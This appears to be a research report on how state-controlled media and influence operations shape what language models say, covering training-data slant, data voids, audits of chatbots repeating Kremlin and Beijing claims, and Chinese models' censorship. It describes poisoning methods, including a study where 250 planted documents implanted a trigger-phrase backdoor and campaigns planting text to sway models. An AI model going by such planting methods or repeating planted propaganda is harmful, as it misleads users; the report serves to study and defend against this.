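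The experiment looks more like Ukraine's method for Siaivo, which also continues the pretraining of an existing model, largely on text from state bodies. It therefore supports the second claim in the case for a national model, that builders at home can make a model resist an adversary's version of events. A modest amount of added text changed answers on political questions. Ukraine will probably need more text to get the same effect, because Gemma 3 was surely trained on more Ukrainian text than Llama 2 was on Chinese.

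It also weakens the third claim, that the model won't simply repeat its own government's line. Training works the same way whether a government's documents are honest or not. If builders add a large body of official text, written in one voice, their model will probably describe the officials who wrote it more favorably, even if nobody intends that.

Training on scripted articles in Chinese also changed answers to questions in other languages. The effect was largest in traditional Chinese, which Taiwan uses, followed by Japanese and then Korean. Of the three, traditional Chinese also shares the most written units with the simplified characters of mainland China, and Korean the fewest. Answers in English changed too, but less. The result for traditional Chinese is the most direct experimental support for Taiwan's worry, since text that Beijing wrote for mainland readers changed a model's answers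 to questions in Taiwan's script. Ukrainian shares an alphabet and much vocabulary with Russian, so Russian text may affect Ukrainian answers similarly, but the researchers did not train a model on Russian state media.

### The same question in two languages

If state media also influence commercial models, those models should give answers more favourable to the Chinese government in Chinese than in English, because a model's answers depend most on its training data in the language of the question. The team registered this prediction in advance and tested it on GPT-3.5, then a widely used OpenAI model. They asked the same questions in both languages and translated each pair of answers into one language. Nine research assistants, who did not know which answer was which, picked the one more favourable to the Chinese government. They chose the answer to the Chinese-language question 75.3% of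 the time. On questions unrelated to China, they chose it about half the time, as expected by chance.

The researchers then used a language model as the judge, which let them compare more models and countries. Larger models showed a bigger gap between the languages. The answer to the question in Chinese was more favourable in 68.8% of comparisons for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus. For OpenAI's models, it was more favourable in 72.6% for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o. If these models are typical, developers can't rely on larger models to solve the problem.

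The gap also appeared when the team replaced their own questions with ones that real people had asked, which matters because researchers can easily write questions that provoke the answer they expect. The team took 822 questions from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All the questions mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party.

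These results may simply reflect that people who write in Chinese think better of China than people who write in English do, even without state influence. The findings on other countries count against this as a full explanation. Several models were also more favorable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese, with the judge preferring the Chinese answer in 53.5% to 77.8% of comparisons, but they showed no clear pattern for Britain or the United States. Patriotism would not make Chinese writers favor North Korea, but China's press might well reflect its foreign policy. The Llama 2 experiment also points to state influence, since scripted articles had more effect than ordinary news about the same events.

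No study here fully separates the effect of what the state wrote from the effect of what it allowed others to write. Even randomly chosen Chinese web pages have been censored, which removes criticism before developers can collect it.

The researchers compared 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of its language's speakers, so that its media dominate the text in that language. They asked the models about 134 questions per country in both the national language and English, and compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index. The less free a country's press, the more the answers in its own language favoured its government. For countries with the freest press, the Claude models gave much the same answers in both languages, and the GPT models were, if anything, slightly more critical of the government in the national language. The pattern held when the researchers used Spanish or Chinese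 instead of English for the comparison.

The researchers acknowledge that this is only a correlation, since countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways. Officials in Kyiv fear influence from a foreign state, but if a model flatters the government of Turkmenistan in Turkmen, no foreign state is responsible, and a model built by that government would probably be no better. Russia isn't among the 37 countries, presumably because too many Russian speakers live elsewhere.

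A government's control of its press becomes foreign influence only when people outside the country use the same language or a closely related one. People in Taiwan do, and so do Ukrainians who ask questions in Russian.

### How far the Nature results go

Waight and colleagues name two main limits. Their measure of state-coordinated media captures only some of the state's direct intervention and almost none of its indirect effects, so their 1.64% figure is probably too low. Also, nobody can compare a commercial model with an identical one trained without state media. The researchers accept that each of the six studies has other possible explanations when taken alone, and they base their conclusion on all six together.

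The models Waight and colleagues tested were ageing by the time their paper appeared, so the team repeated the memorisation test, the Chinese-English comparison and the 37-country comparison on the newest models. They report that the findings replicated, and they publish the results on an interactive website. They also warn that future systems may behave differently. A company could hide how a model's answers differ between languages by internally translating every question into English, but Chinese state media would still be in the training data.

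A more favourable answer may still be true. An answer that mentions China's fall in poverty before its censorship would count as more favourable to the government than one that mentions them in the opposite order, although both contain the same facts. The studies therefore show a slant in models' answers but don't measure how often the models repeat falsehoods.

A political slant absorbed from training data may survive post-training. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) found evidence of this for ordinary left-right politics in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* They sampled the mostly English training data of three open models, OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, and rated its stance on eight issues such as migration and welfare. The stances in the data correlated closely with those the models expressed (0.88, where 1 would be perfect). In most of the models,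 the match was present before post-training and persisted after it. Eight issues is a small basis for a correlation, and none of them concerns a foreign state's claims, but the result makes it less likely that post-training routinely removes what a model learned earlier.

### When independent outlets block the crawlers

The supply of free news is also shifting towards governments that control their media. In October 2026, *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* presented 118 million state media articles extracted from the FineWeb collections, which developers use for pretraining. The paper defines state media as any outlet that a government owns, runs or heavily influences, including public broadcasters such as the BBC. It uses ratings from the State Media Monitor database to separate outlets with independent editors from those the government controls.

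In the English part of the collection, controlled outlets supplied 39% of state media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. Their share jumped in 2016, when the number of controlled pages more than doubled. It jumped again in 2024 because independent outlets told web crawlers to stay away far more often than controlled outlets did.

Suppose a crawl gathers 60 pages from controlled outlets and 40 from independent ones. If the independent outlets then block the crawler and only 5 of their pages get through, the controlled share rises from 60% to 92%, even though no government has published more. Independent publishers tend to want payment for their work, whereas Waight and colleagues note that state-owned outlets often have no paywall.

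The 93% is a share of a shrinking total. State media of all kinds fell from 0.36% of English pages in 2013 to 0.19% in 2025. That means controlled outlets rose from about 14 pages in every 10,000 to about 18, while independent public broadcasters fell from about 22 to about 1. Their near disappearance from the training data is the main change. These figures don't cover private newspapers, many of which have also tried to stop AI companies from using their work, so the loss of independent reporting is probably larger than the figures show.

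A "controlled" rating doesn't mean an outlet is hostile, either. In 2025 State Media Monitor moved the US Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America and Radio Free Europe, into the controlled group. Controlled pages from the United States now outnumber those from Russia, about 9.2 million to 8.3 million. The analysis uses the 2025 ratings for every year, but with the 2022 ratings the controlled share still rises from 33% to 82%.

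State media matter more in languages with little text. In Uyghur, the language of a mostly Muslim people in western China, state media supply 17.8% of the pages in the collection. Government-controlled outlets supply 58.5% of those, or about a tenth of all the Uyghur pages. In Chinese, state media of any kind supply only 0.2% of pages, because so many other people write in the language.

That tenth may not come from Chinese government outlets, however, because the controlled group also includes Radio Free Asia, an American-funded broadcaster that has reported extensively on China's detention of Uyghurs. A model trained on Uyghur text may therefore have learned from both the Chinese government and one of its critics. Finding out which supplied more of the text would require counting pages by outlet.

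The audit also tested what happens when a model fetches state media while answering, by giving models articles from different countries' state media and asking about disputed territories. The answers shifted towards the claims of whichever country's articles the model received. The shift was strongest for articles in English, which governments write mainly for foreigners. Such articles also made a model's answers to the same question vary more between languages.

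State media in training data seem to affect models most in the state's own language, while English articles have the most effect when models retrieve them. So a country whose own language protects it from a neighbour's ordinary web pages can still be exposed through search.

### Planting text on purpose

The Publicity Department wanted the scripted articles to persuade Chinese newspaper readers, not to influence ChatGPT, and most of the articles are older than ChatGPT. Waight and colleagues think the influence on models has so far been indirect and unintended, a by-product of controlling the press at home. LLM grooming, by contrast, requires someone to publish text in order to influence models.

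The Pravda network is the best-known operation suspected of influencing models through training data. DFRLab's measurements of its growth in Common Crawl show that such an operation can get its text archived. The network makes this easy by giving crawlers a directory of its pages. But its roughly 40,000 archived English pages equal only about one in 50,000 of the items in a single monthly release, while state-coordinated text made up about one in 61 Chinese documents in CulturaX. The ratios aren't directly comparable because Common Crawl covers all languages, but the Chinese text, a by-product of censorship, clearly gives models far more to learn from than the Pravda network does.

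DFRLab expects the Pravda pages to "almost certainly skew" future models on subjects that interest Russia, but its own tests support a more cautious view. It gave the 405-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3.1, which had not gone through post-training, the opening sentence of each of several articles to see whether the model would complete them. It couldn't test Pravda this way because the model's training text ended in December 2023, before the network published most of its pages.

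The model did reproduce, almost word for word, an article by RT, the Russian state broadcaster, about supposed "biolabs" in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived it at least 17 times in 2023. But the model reproduced nothing from Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 pages from its main site that year. Meta may have filtered those pages out or removed them as duplicates.

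A Chinese operation that Google named Glassbridge failed to get its articles into Common Crawl's archive. Its sites load articles with JavaScript, code that runs in the reader's browser. Common Crawl's software doesn't run JavaScript, so the archive saved empty pages. Some paid press releases on the same sites were in plain text, and the archive did save those. Llama almost exactly completed one of them, the Chinese state broadcaster's announcement of a documentary about the Iraq war.

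So success depends partly on luck and partly on how carefully developers clean their data. Operators can fix a technical mistake like Glassbridge's once they learn of it, and DFRLab's report describes it. DFRLab has shown only that a model can recite an article when given its first sentence, not that the model would use the article to answer an ordinary question about biolabs.

Research on planted documents gives some reason to worry about even small numbers of them. DFRLab cites an experiment that Anthropic published in October 2025 with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. In models with up to 13 billion parameters, 250 planted documents were enough to cause gibberish output whenever a rare trigger phrase appeared. The number needed stayed about the same as model size increased, although larger models were trained on much more clean text.

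The result does not show that 250 articles could make a model say that Ukrainians staged the Bucha massacre. Thousands of reports contradict that story, whereas a made-up trigger phrase appears nowhere else in the training data, so nothing there contradicts what the planted documents teach. The result is more relevant to subjects that almost nobody else has written about, such as an obscure laboratory or a minor local politician, because a few hundred pages may be most of the training data on them.

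Waight and colleagues expect an institution to influence models most when it publishes a great deal, repeats the same wording, and writes in a language that is scarce online and spoken mainly in one country. They found signs that official vaccination advice influences models in the same way, so the effect isn't limited to propaganda. An English-language campaign largely fails the last condition because English is abundant online and spoken in many countries. A campaign that used machine translation to publish many identical stories in Latvian or Georgian would meet all three conditions. It wouldn't be the main publisher in that language, but it would face far less competing text than a campaign in English.

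Deliberately planted text and domestic censorship call for different responses from developers. Developers can block the known sites of a network that plants text, but filtering can't restore articles that editors in Beijing were afraid to print. To fill those gaps, they can only add text from elsewhere, such as Taiwanese newspapers or the work of exiles, and train models to use what they have learned in other languages.

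### China's plans to supply data

China now also wants to provide training data openly. *China wants to shape what the World's AI knows* (Pierson and Wang, 2026), a *New York Times* report from August 2026, describes an effort by Beijing to have its data influence the world's chatbots. On the same day, the Israeli newspaper Globes published *עד 2028* (טרבלסי, 2026), with a headline about China's plan to take over the answers that chatbots give by 2028. The plan with the 2028 deadline comes from China's National Data Administration, which published a draft in April and the final version in June.

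The April draft of the National Data Administration's *Initiative to Promote the Construction of High-Quality Industrial Datasets* (2026) calls for datasets on manufacturing, farming, energy, health care and transport, among other fields, and for text, images and machine readings to train robots and self-driving cars. It also proposes that universities teach data labelling and that companies trade datasets on exchanges. Its references to the rest of the world mainly encourage Chinese organisations to take part in "the global data ecosystem", and it doesn't propose to change what foreign chatbots say about China.

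The plan also addresses a real shortage of Chinese-language data, which a government could want to fix without a propaganda motive. Stan (2026) reports in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* that Chinese makes up 1.3% of the content on the web, against nearly half for English, and that large platforms such as WeChat don't share their data with other developers. Pierson and Wang describe how researchers in Beijing tested an early ChatGPT in Chinese and found that it called the basketball player Yao Ming a woman.

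Hoffman (2026), in *Databases Centralized for AI Development*, quotes Chinese technical standards from August 2025 that list a "correct" viewpoint as one mark of a high-quality dataset and rule out content that violates socialist core values. Any dataset that meets those standards, even one mostly about crop diseases, has therefore passed a political filter before anyone uses it. Hoffman sees the plan as serving both economic growth and the party's control over society.

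The headline's claim rests more on what China has done alongside the plan. Christian Daily International's *China's propaganda is already shaping what AI tells the world* (2026), a summary of the *Times* report, says that in July Beijing promised to share data with dozens of developing countries. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory has also released WanJuan, a large collection that covers subjects including history, law and current events and aims to reflect "mainstream Chinese values". It is available in Chinese, Arabic, Korean, Russian, Thai and Vietnamese. Kenton Thibaut of the Atlantic Council told the *Times* that Beijing's overall goal is "to make the world safer for the party".

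This is more open than anything the Pravda network does, because a developer who downloads WanJuan can see who made it and choose not to use it. But people who use the resulting model won't know who made the data. Brandon Stewart, one of the researchers behind the *Nature* paper, told the *Times* that AI "disconnects the messenger from the message".

OpenAI and Google have plenty of other text and little need for WanJuan. It would be much more tempting to a government that wants a national model in Thai or Arabic but has little money to collect data. That government would get a free, clean collection in its own language, along with Beijing's account of Taiwan or Tiananmen. Continued pretraining would strengthen the effect on the model's answers, since the Llama 2 experiment suggests that a few thousand slanted articles can be enough to change them when the base model was trained on little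 other text in the language.

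## How often chatbots repeat hostile states' claims

Chatbots follow their company's instructions and usually search the web, so a government can't infer from a slant in the pretraining text alone how often ChatGPT or Gemini gives its citizens the Kremlin's version of events. Several groups have tried to measure this directly, and their results range from 5% to about 70%.

How often chatbots are found to repeat hostile states' claims depends more on the test than on the chatbot. Auditors find high rates when they ask about obscure stories that only Russian sites carry, or when they count every link to a Russian site. They find low rates when they ask about a wide range of subjects and count only answers that endorse a false claim.

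### The Pravda network and the 33% figure

The best-known figure comes from NewsGuard's *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025), which reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false stories from the Pravda network 33% of the time. The chatbots debunked the stories in about 48% of cases and gave no clear answer in the rest. NewsGuard asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok, Copilot, Meta AI, Mistral's Le Chat and three smaller products about 15 stories that the network had spread between April 2022 and February 2025.

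Sadeghi and Blachez concluded that the people behind the network write for AI systems rather than human readers. The network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, yet The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that one of the network's sites drew fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. Sadeghi and Blachez also quote John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow, telling a conference of Russian officials in January 2025 that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". DFRLab also thinks the network is almost certainly meant to influence language models.

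It is easier to show that the network intends to influence chatbots than that it succeeds. The network mostly republishes what other Russian outlets write, so a chatbot that repeats one of its stories may have found it elsewhere. Alyukov and colleagues, in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, add that NewsGuard published neither its full set of questions nor its scoring rules, and relied on obscure questions designed to get past safety filters. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest, since at the time of the audit it launched a service to protect models from foreign influence operations.

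In April 2025, a month after NewsGuard's report, Alyukov and colleagues put 13 questions in English to four chatbots (ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2). Five questions came from NewsGuard, three were about false claims that major media had widely debunked, and five closely matched obscure stories on Pravda sites. The team asked each chatbot every question four times from Britain and four times from Switzerland, which gave 416 answers. Only 21 (5%) supported a false claim. Links to Pravda sites appeared in 34 answers (8%), and only four of those used the links to support a false claim. All 34 came in response to NewsGuard's questions or the team's own questions about biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia.

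The low figure is based on few questions, though. Each question produced 32 answers, so one more question that every chatbot got wrong would have raised the rate from 5% to about 13%.

In *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, Greene and Shapiro (2026) describe the largest audit, which they published in December in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Their software used Kremlin propaganda and news reports about Ukraine to write 6,000 questions, put them to five leading models and collected nearly 90,000 answers. Fewer than 10% of the answers agreed with Kremlin narratives, even when the question concerned a narrative that propagandists were promoting, and the rate was lower still for general questions about Ukraine. More than half of the answers that did present the Kremlin's view also cast doubt on it.

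Greene and Shapiro think earlier audits overstated the problem mainly because they were too small. Their preprint, *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs* (2026), also criticises those audits for choosing questions opaquely and ignoring how much a model's answers vary. Letting software write the questions removes the temptation to pick the ones that chatbots get wrong. But a sample of what propagandists promote will contain many well-known themes, such as NATO's supposed guilt for the war, on which chatbots can find plenty of reliable reporting. The average for such a sample can hide much higher rates of repeating propaganda on obscure themes.

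### Stories that nobody else has covered

For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index, a non-profit that tracks sites spreading disinformation, asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream media barely cover. Each model gave 128 answers on false or contested claims. Claude repeated the claim in 70% of its answers and Mistral in 71%.

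One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. Russia had not, but its Defence Ministry had claimed otherwise and state media had repeated the claim. Mistral answered without caveat that Russia had taken control of the village as of August 2026.

The researchers asked Mistral the question eight times and got four kinds of answer. One answer said there was no evidence that Russia had taken the village. Others attributed the claim to the ministry, some with a warning and some without, and the rest stated it as fact. If the researchers asked every question eight times, the 128 answers came from only 16 questions.

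Volnoye also shows that a data void can form without anyone planning it. Newspapers rarely report that something has not happened, such as a village falling, so a false claim that it has is the only account online until somebody notices and rebuts it.

Chatbots did much better on claims that somebody had already checked. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American public radio network NPR worked with NewsGuard to test six chatbots on 15 false stories that Russia, China and Iran, or groups aligned with them, had spread since December 2025. NewsGuard had already checked all 15. In July the team asked each chatbot two questions about each story, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. When the team asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had shelled,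 all six corrected the false premise.

Nilsson-Julien (2026) reports in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* that the British think tank Demos tested five models on 50 claims from ten articles by the Foundation to Battle Injustice. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary group, founded this fake human rights organisation, which both the EU and the United States have sanctioned. One claim was that Ukraine puts the bodies of dead soldiers into meat products. The researchers asked about the claims in English, German and French. In 16.6% of the answers, the model endorsed the foundation's claims or treated them as a legitimate part of the debate. Another 30.9% discussed the subject without telling the user that the source was under sanctions, and 52% rejected or debunked the claims in some way.

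OpenAI objected that the researchers had used a retired model that only developers could reach, and Mistral similarly distinguished its raw models from its finished assistant. The objection is reasonable because a finished chatbot has instructions and filters that a raw model lacks, so the 16.6% figure may be too high for the products most people use. But many companies build services on these raw models, and their customers get whatever protection those companies add.

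Miller (2026), who led the Demos research, explains in *AI Manipulation* why the foundation's pages turned up so often. The team found that 98% of the pages it checked let AI crawlers copy their text without limit. The articles were full of statistics, rarely qualified their claims and cited chains of invented sources. Other sites in the same operation repeated the material, so a chatbot that looked for a second source found one. Across 3,000 answers, the models cited the operation through 437 different links.

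These findings don't settle whether LLM grooming or data voids are to blame, but they narrow the argument. Successful grooming, as Alyukov and colleagues argue, would show up across all kinds of questions, but Maristany de las Casas, of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, found just two links to the Pravda network in 300 answers about the war. Greene and Shapiro found some links to the network, but far more to reliable news. So there is little sign that publishing in bulk has changed chatbots' answers on subjects that the rest of the press covers. On subjects it ignores, a few well-made pages or a press release from Russia's Defence Ministry seem to be enough to influence the answers. This fits GDI's attempt to block 191 hostile sites from Claude's searches, which removed the sites but, in a small test, apparently not the claims.

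A commentary in Riddle, which publishes analysis of Russia, gives much the same explanation for the audits' conflicting results. According to the commentary, false stories are likely to thrive on obscure topics until they attract attention and systematic rebuttal. Morgan Wack, a University of Zurich researcher interviewed by NPR, has also found that AI tools make more mistakes when dubious sources are plentiful and reliable ones scarce. But a chatbot can sometimes find reliable information that an ordinary reader would miss. Mike Caulfield, an expert on digital literacy, told NPR about conspiracy theories that had been debunked only in a Turkish-language article, which the chatbot found and summarised in English.

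### What counts as repeating a claim

Claude also answered the question about Volnoye. It reported the Defence Ministry's statement that Russian troops had "liberated" the village, named the state outlets Sputnik and TASS as its sources, and added that it could find no independent confirmation.

Auditors would disagree on how to score this answer. GDI counts it as repeating the claim. Maristany de las Casas would count it too, because it cites Russian state media. NPR would probably fail it as muddled, because it examines the sources properly but never says that the claim is false. Alyukov and colleagues would probably pass it, because it doesn't confirm the claim. Greene and Shapiro would count the citations but not the Kremlin's version of events, which the answer partly corrects.

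GDI's failure rates depend heavily on what counts as a failure. Claude flagged or contradicted the claim in 60% of the answers that repeated it, and Mistral did so in 20%. If those answers count as passes, the failure rate falls from 70% to 28% for Claude and from 71% to about 57% for Mistral. If only answers that present the claim as true count as failures, it falls to about 20% for Claude and 34% for Mistral. That is still high, but in the same range as NewsGuard's 33%.

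The failure rate also depends on whether refusals count as failures. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Leading AI chatbots spread Russian disinformation narratives, new research shows* breaks down the 570 answers in an earlier NewsGuard audit. Chatbots repeated the false story outright in 152 answers, repeated it with a disclaimer in 29, refused in 144 and debunked it in 245. The failure rate is 27% if only outright repetition counts, 32% if repetition with a disclaimer also counts, and 57% if refusals count too. NewsGuard's own "fail rate" of 40%, reported in June 2025, included 11.5 percentage points of non-answers.

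Whether chatbots seem to be getting better or worse depends partly on the measure used. According to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), ten leading AI tools repeated false claims on topics in the news 18% of the time in August 2024 and 35% a year later. Refusals fell from 31% to zero over that year because chatbots had begun to search the web. If every answer was false, a refusal or a debunk, the share of debunks also rose, from 51% to 65%. In January 2026, NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) put the share of false answers at just over 28%. These tests cover all kinds of false news claims, including ones with no state behind them.

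Studies that count citations give the least comparable figures. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a hawkish Washington think tank, put about 180 questions on Gaza, Ukraine and Taiwan to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini and asked for sources each time. State-aligned media appeared in 57% of the answers. That figure would be much lower without Al Jazeera, which Qatar's government mostly funds and which FDD says appeared 52% of the time. A third of the questions were about Gaza, which Al Jazeera covers more than almost any other outlet.

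FDD also accepts that chatbots' answers are often more balanced than the sources they cite, but it worries that users who click through to check an answer will land on propaganda. It blames the prevalence of state media on paywalls and crawler blocks, which also keep independent outlets out of training data. It cites a study in which 71% of major news sites blocked AI systems from fetching their pages to answer questions.

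NPR found that Claude cited state-aligned sources more often when it failed to debunk a story than when it succeeded, so citations are some guide to accuracy. But a chatbot may also fetch propaganda because a user asked for it. In June and August 2026, Reporters Without Borders asked chatbots for articles from RT and Sputnik, which the EU has banned. The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026) reports that those three chatbots complied, Gemini and Mistral's chatbot did so after repeated requests, and only Meta AI refused. This is a problem for enforcing sanctions, but it doesn't mislead a user who asked for RT.

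The table lists the main audits from the lowest rate to the highest.

| Audit | What it tested | Questions | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alyukov and colleagues, 2025 | 4 chatbots | 13 questions on Kremlin claims, from famous to obscure; 416 answers | Answer supports a false claim | 5% |
| Greene and Shapiro, 2026 | 5 models | 6,000 questions from propaganda and news; nearly 90,000 answers | Answer agrees with a Kremlin narrative | Under 10% |
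| Demos, in Nilsson-Julien, 2026 | 5 models, in developers' versions | 50 claims from one sanctioned outlet; 3,000 answers | Answer endorses the claims or treats them as legitimate | 16.6% |
| Maristany de las Casas, 2025 | 4 chatbots | 15 questions on the war in five languages; 300 answers | Answer cites a Russian state-linked source | 18% |
| NPR with NewsGuard, 2026 | 6 chatbots | 30 questions on 15 recent false stories | Anything short of a clear debunk | About 25% |
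| NewsGuard, in Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025 | 10 chatbots | 15 false stories from the Pravda network | Answer repeats the story | 33% |
| FDD, 2026 | 3 chatbots | About 180 questions on three conflicts | Answer cites a state-aligned outlet, including Al Jazeera | 57% |
| GDI, 2026 | 2 models | Subjects without mainstream coverage; 128 answers each | Answer repeats the claim, even with a warning | 70% and 71% |

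### Wording, subject and language

The wording of a question also affects how often chatbots cite Russian state-linked sources. Maristany de las Casas asked about each of five subjects in three ways. Chatbots cited such a source in response to 11% of neutral questions, 18% of questions with a pro-Russian assumption, and 24% of requests for material to support a fixed pro-Russian view. ChatGPT was the most sensitive to wording and cited Russian sources nearly three times as often for these requests as for neutral questions, while Grok cited about as many whatever the wording.

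The subject of the question mattered about as much. Nearly a quarter of answers about Ukraine's military recruitment cited a Russian state-linked source, while far fewer answers about Ukrainian refugees did. Answers about war crimes more often cited Reuters and United Nations press releases. Some of the complaints in Russian media about Ukrainian recruitment are true, and Western outlets have published less about recruitment than about the invasion itself. The samples are small, with each chatbot answering 15 questions per subject, so Grok's 40% on recruitment represents six answers.

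Maristany de las Casas found little difference between English, Spanish, French, German and Italian, but NewsGuard found a large difference when it included Russian and Chinese. The Social Science Research Council reports failure rates of 55% in Russian and 51% in Chinese, compared with 43% in English and 34% in French, counting refusals as failures. The two results are compatible because the difference appears mainly in languages that an adversary's media dominate. NewsGuard also tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims that suited Beijing. They repeated the claims more often in Mandarin than in English, which NewsGuard attributed to the influence of China's state-sponsored content on Mandarin-language websites. Waight and colleagues found a similar pattern in commercial models' opinions of the Chinese government.

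There is a gap in the evidence that Ukraine and Taiwan most need. NPR and Alyukov and colleagues asked only in English, and Demos and Maristany de las Casas only in Western European languages. Their low or moderate rates are weak evidence of how often chatbots repeat hostile states' claims to a Ukrainian who asks in Russian or a Taiwanese who asks in Mandarin. The NewsGuard results suggest that both get such claims more often.

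Companies' models differ in how well they resist Russian propaganda, according to a test built by the Estonian Language Institute. The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?* reports that the test covers 60 models and uses 75 questions in three languages on 14 propaganda narratives. Claude models ranked highest, and Mistral's were in the bottom third. A Claude model also graded the answers and might have favoured those that resembled its own, although experts from the Estonian site Propastop checked its grading.

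Mistral's low ranking is easier to trust because other testers also got poor results from it. In April 2026 NewsGuard tested Mistral's free chatbot on ten false claims about the war in Iran from Russian, Chinese and Iranian sources. The chatbot repeated them 50% of the time in English and 56.6% in French. The Decoder's *Mistral's Le Chat spreads Iran war disinformation* reports that the rate reached 60% when the question assumed the claim was true. In a similar study, at least 12 of Mistral's answers referred to sanctioned sources such as RT and Sputnik (Euronews, 2026). Mistral is the best-known European AI company, and its European origin has evidently not protected its models from repeating such claims.

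Greene and Shapiro found that none of the big American models did best overall. Gemini cited no Kremlin sites, Claude almost always corrected the Kremlin's perspective, and ChatGPT rarely agreed with it. Each company therefore handles one part of the problem better than the others do.

### What people actually ask

Ordinary users are less likely to get a hostile state's claim than these rates suggest, because they seldom ask about such claims. If, for illustration, one question in 1,000 concerned a planted story and chatbots repeated such stories at NewsGuard's rate of 33%, then 330 answers in a million would repeat one, or about one in 3,000. At GDI's rate, 700 would. If only one question in 10,000 concerned a planted story, NewsGuard's rate would give 33.

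Nobody outside the companies knows which assumption is closest. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that AI companies publish aggregated data on how people use their products, which would answer the question better than another audit. Google told NPR that the test questions were rare and unrepresentative of normal use.

Small error rates on common questions could matter as much as large ones on rare questions. Suppose 1% of questions concern the war in Ukraine in some ordinary way, and 3% of the answers to them lean towards the Kremlin. That would add 300 such answers per million questions, nearly as many as the planted stories account for. Greene and Shapiro's finding that ordinary questions produce lower error rates is therefore at least as important as the audits' findings on planted stories.

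An average also obscures differences between users. People who have just seen a rumour on social media are the most likely to ask a chatbot about it, so such questions are not rare among them. Whether the chatbot helps them depends on what they would have done otherwise. NPR compared the chatbots with ordinary search engines and counted a search as a failure only if every relevant link on the first page repeated the false story uncritically. Even by that generous standard, the search engines failed more often than the chatbots. One of the four engines was Russia's Yandex, which may have raised the group's failure rate.

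The AI summaries that search engines now place above their links did worse than both the links and the chatbots. Google's summaries debunked most of the false stories, but Microsoft Bing's debunked fewer than half. People who type a question into Google see such a summary without choosing to consult a chatbot, and Google doesn't let them switch it off.

Espreso reports an estimate that chatbots sent at least 300,000 visits to eight Kremlin-linked sites, including RT and Sputnik, in the last three months of 2025. That is roughly 3,300 visits a day, a small fraction of the sites' traffic. The estimate includes people who were already looking for RT but not those who read a chatbot's answer without clicking through.

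None of the audits measures whether the answers change anyone's mind. A caveat might keep readers from believing a false claim, but it might also come too late. Meta AI told NPR's testers that a story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France came from the French magazine *Le Point*, which had published no such report. The chatbot did not say until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation.

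The audits also miss slanted framing of the kind Nester fears. *Propaganda Signals in LLMs* (2026) compares models' accounts of the war by their framing, emotional language, treatment of sources and choice of place names. Each model had a stable leaning that tests of factual accuracy did not detect.

The first claim in the case for a national model is that hostile states change what widely used models say by enough to matter. This is true of today's chatbots on obscure subjects, such as a village at the front, a minor official or a story that appeared yesterday. On these subjects, a chatbot may state a Russian claim as fact in a fifth or a third of its answers. On subjects that the world's press covers heavily, such as Bucha or who started the war, the effect in English is small. It is probably larger in Russian and Mandarin, but the audits are too limited to show how much.

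National language models are poorly suited to fixing this pattern. Ukraine is supplying Siaivo with archives, official acts and scholarly works, which will help it explain the history of Crimea but contain nothing about Volnoye in the summer of 2026. To answer a question about who held the village then, Siaivo would have to search the same web as Mistral, and it would find the same Russian Defence Ministry statement unless a Ukrainian journalist had written that Ukraine still held the village.

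## When the widely used model comes from a state that controls its answers

China has legal power over the companies that make DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi, so unlike Russia, it doesn't have to get its claims onto web pages to influence what models say. This mattered little abroad until 2025, when many people there began using Chinese models because they are good, cheap and easy to adapt. A government could import Beijing's influence by building its national model on one of them.

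### What Chinese models answer

The best-known test comes from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones from OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025. It asked 190 open questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. The DeepSeek models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as the American ones, as NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports. (NIST is the standards agency that houses CAISI.)

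The rates behind that ratio are fairly low, at 12% for DeepSeek V3.1 in Chinese and 5% in English, against 2–3% for the American models (Ticong, 2025, *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*). CAISI also works for a government that wants people to buy American AI. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the results showed that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted".

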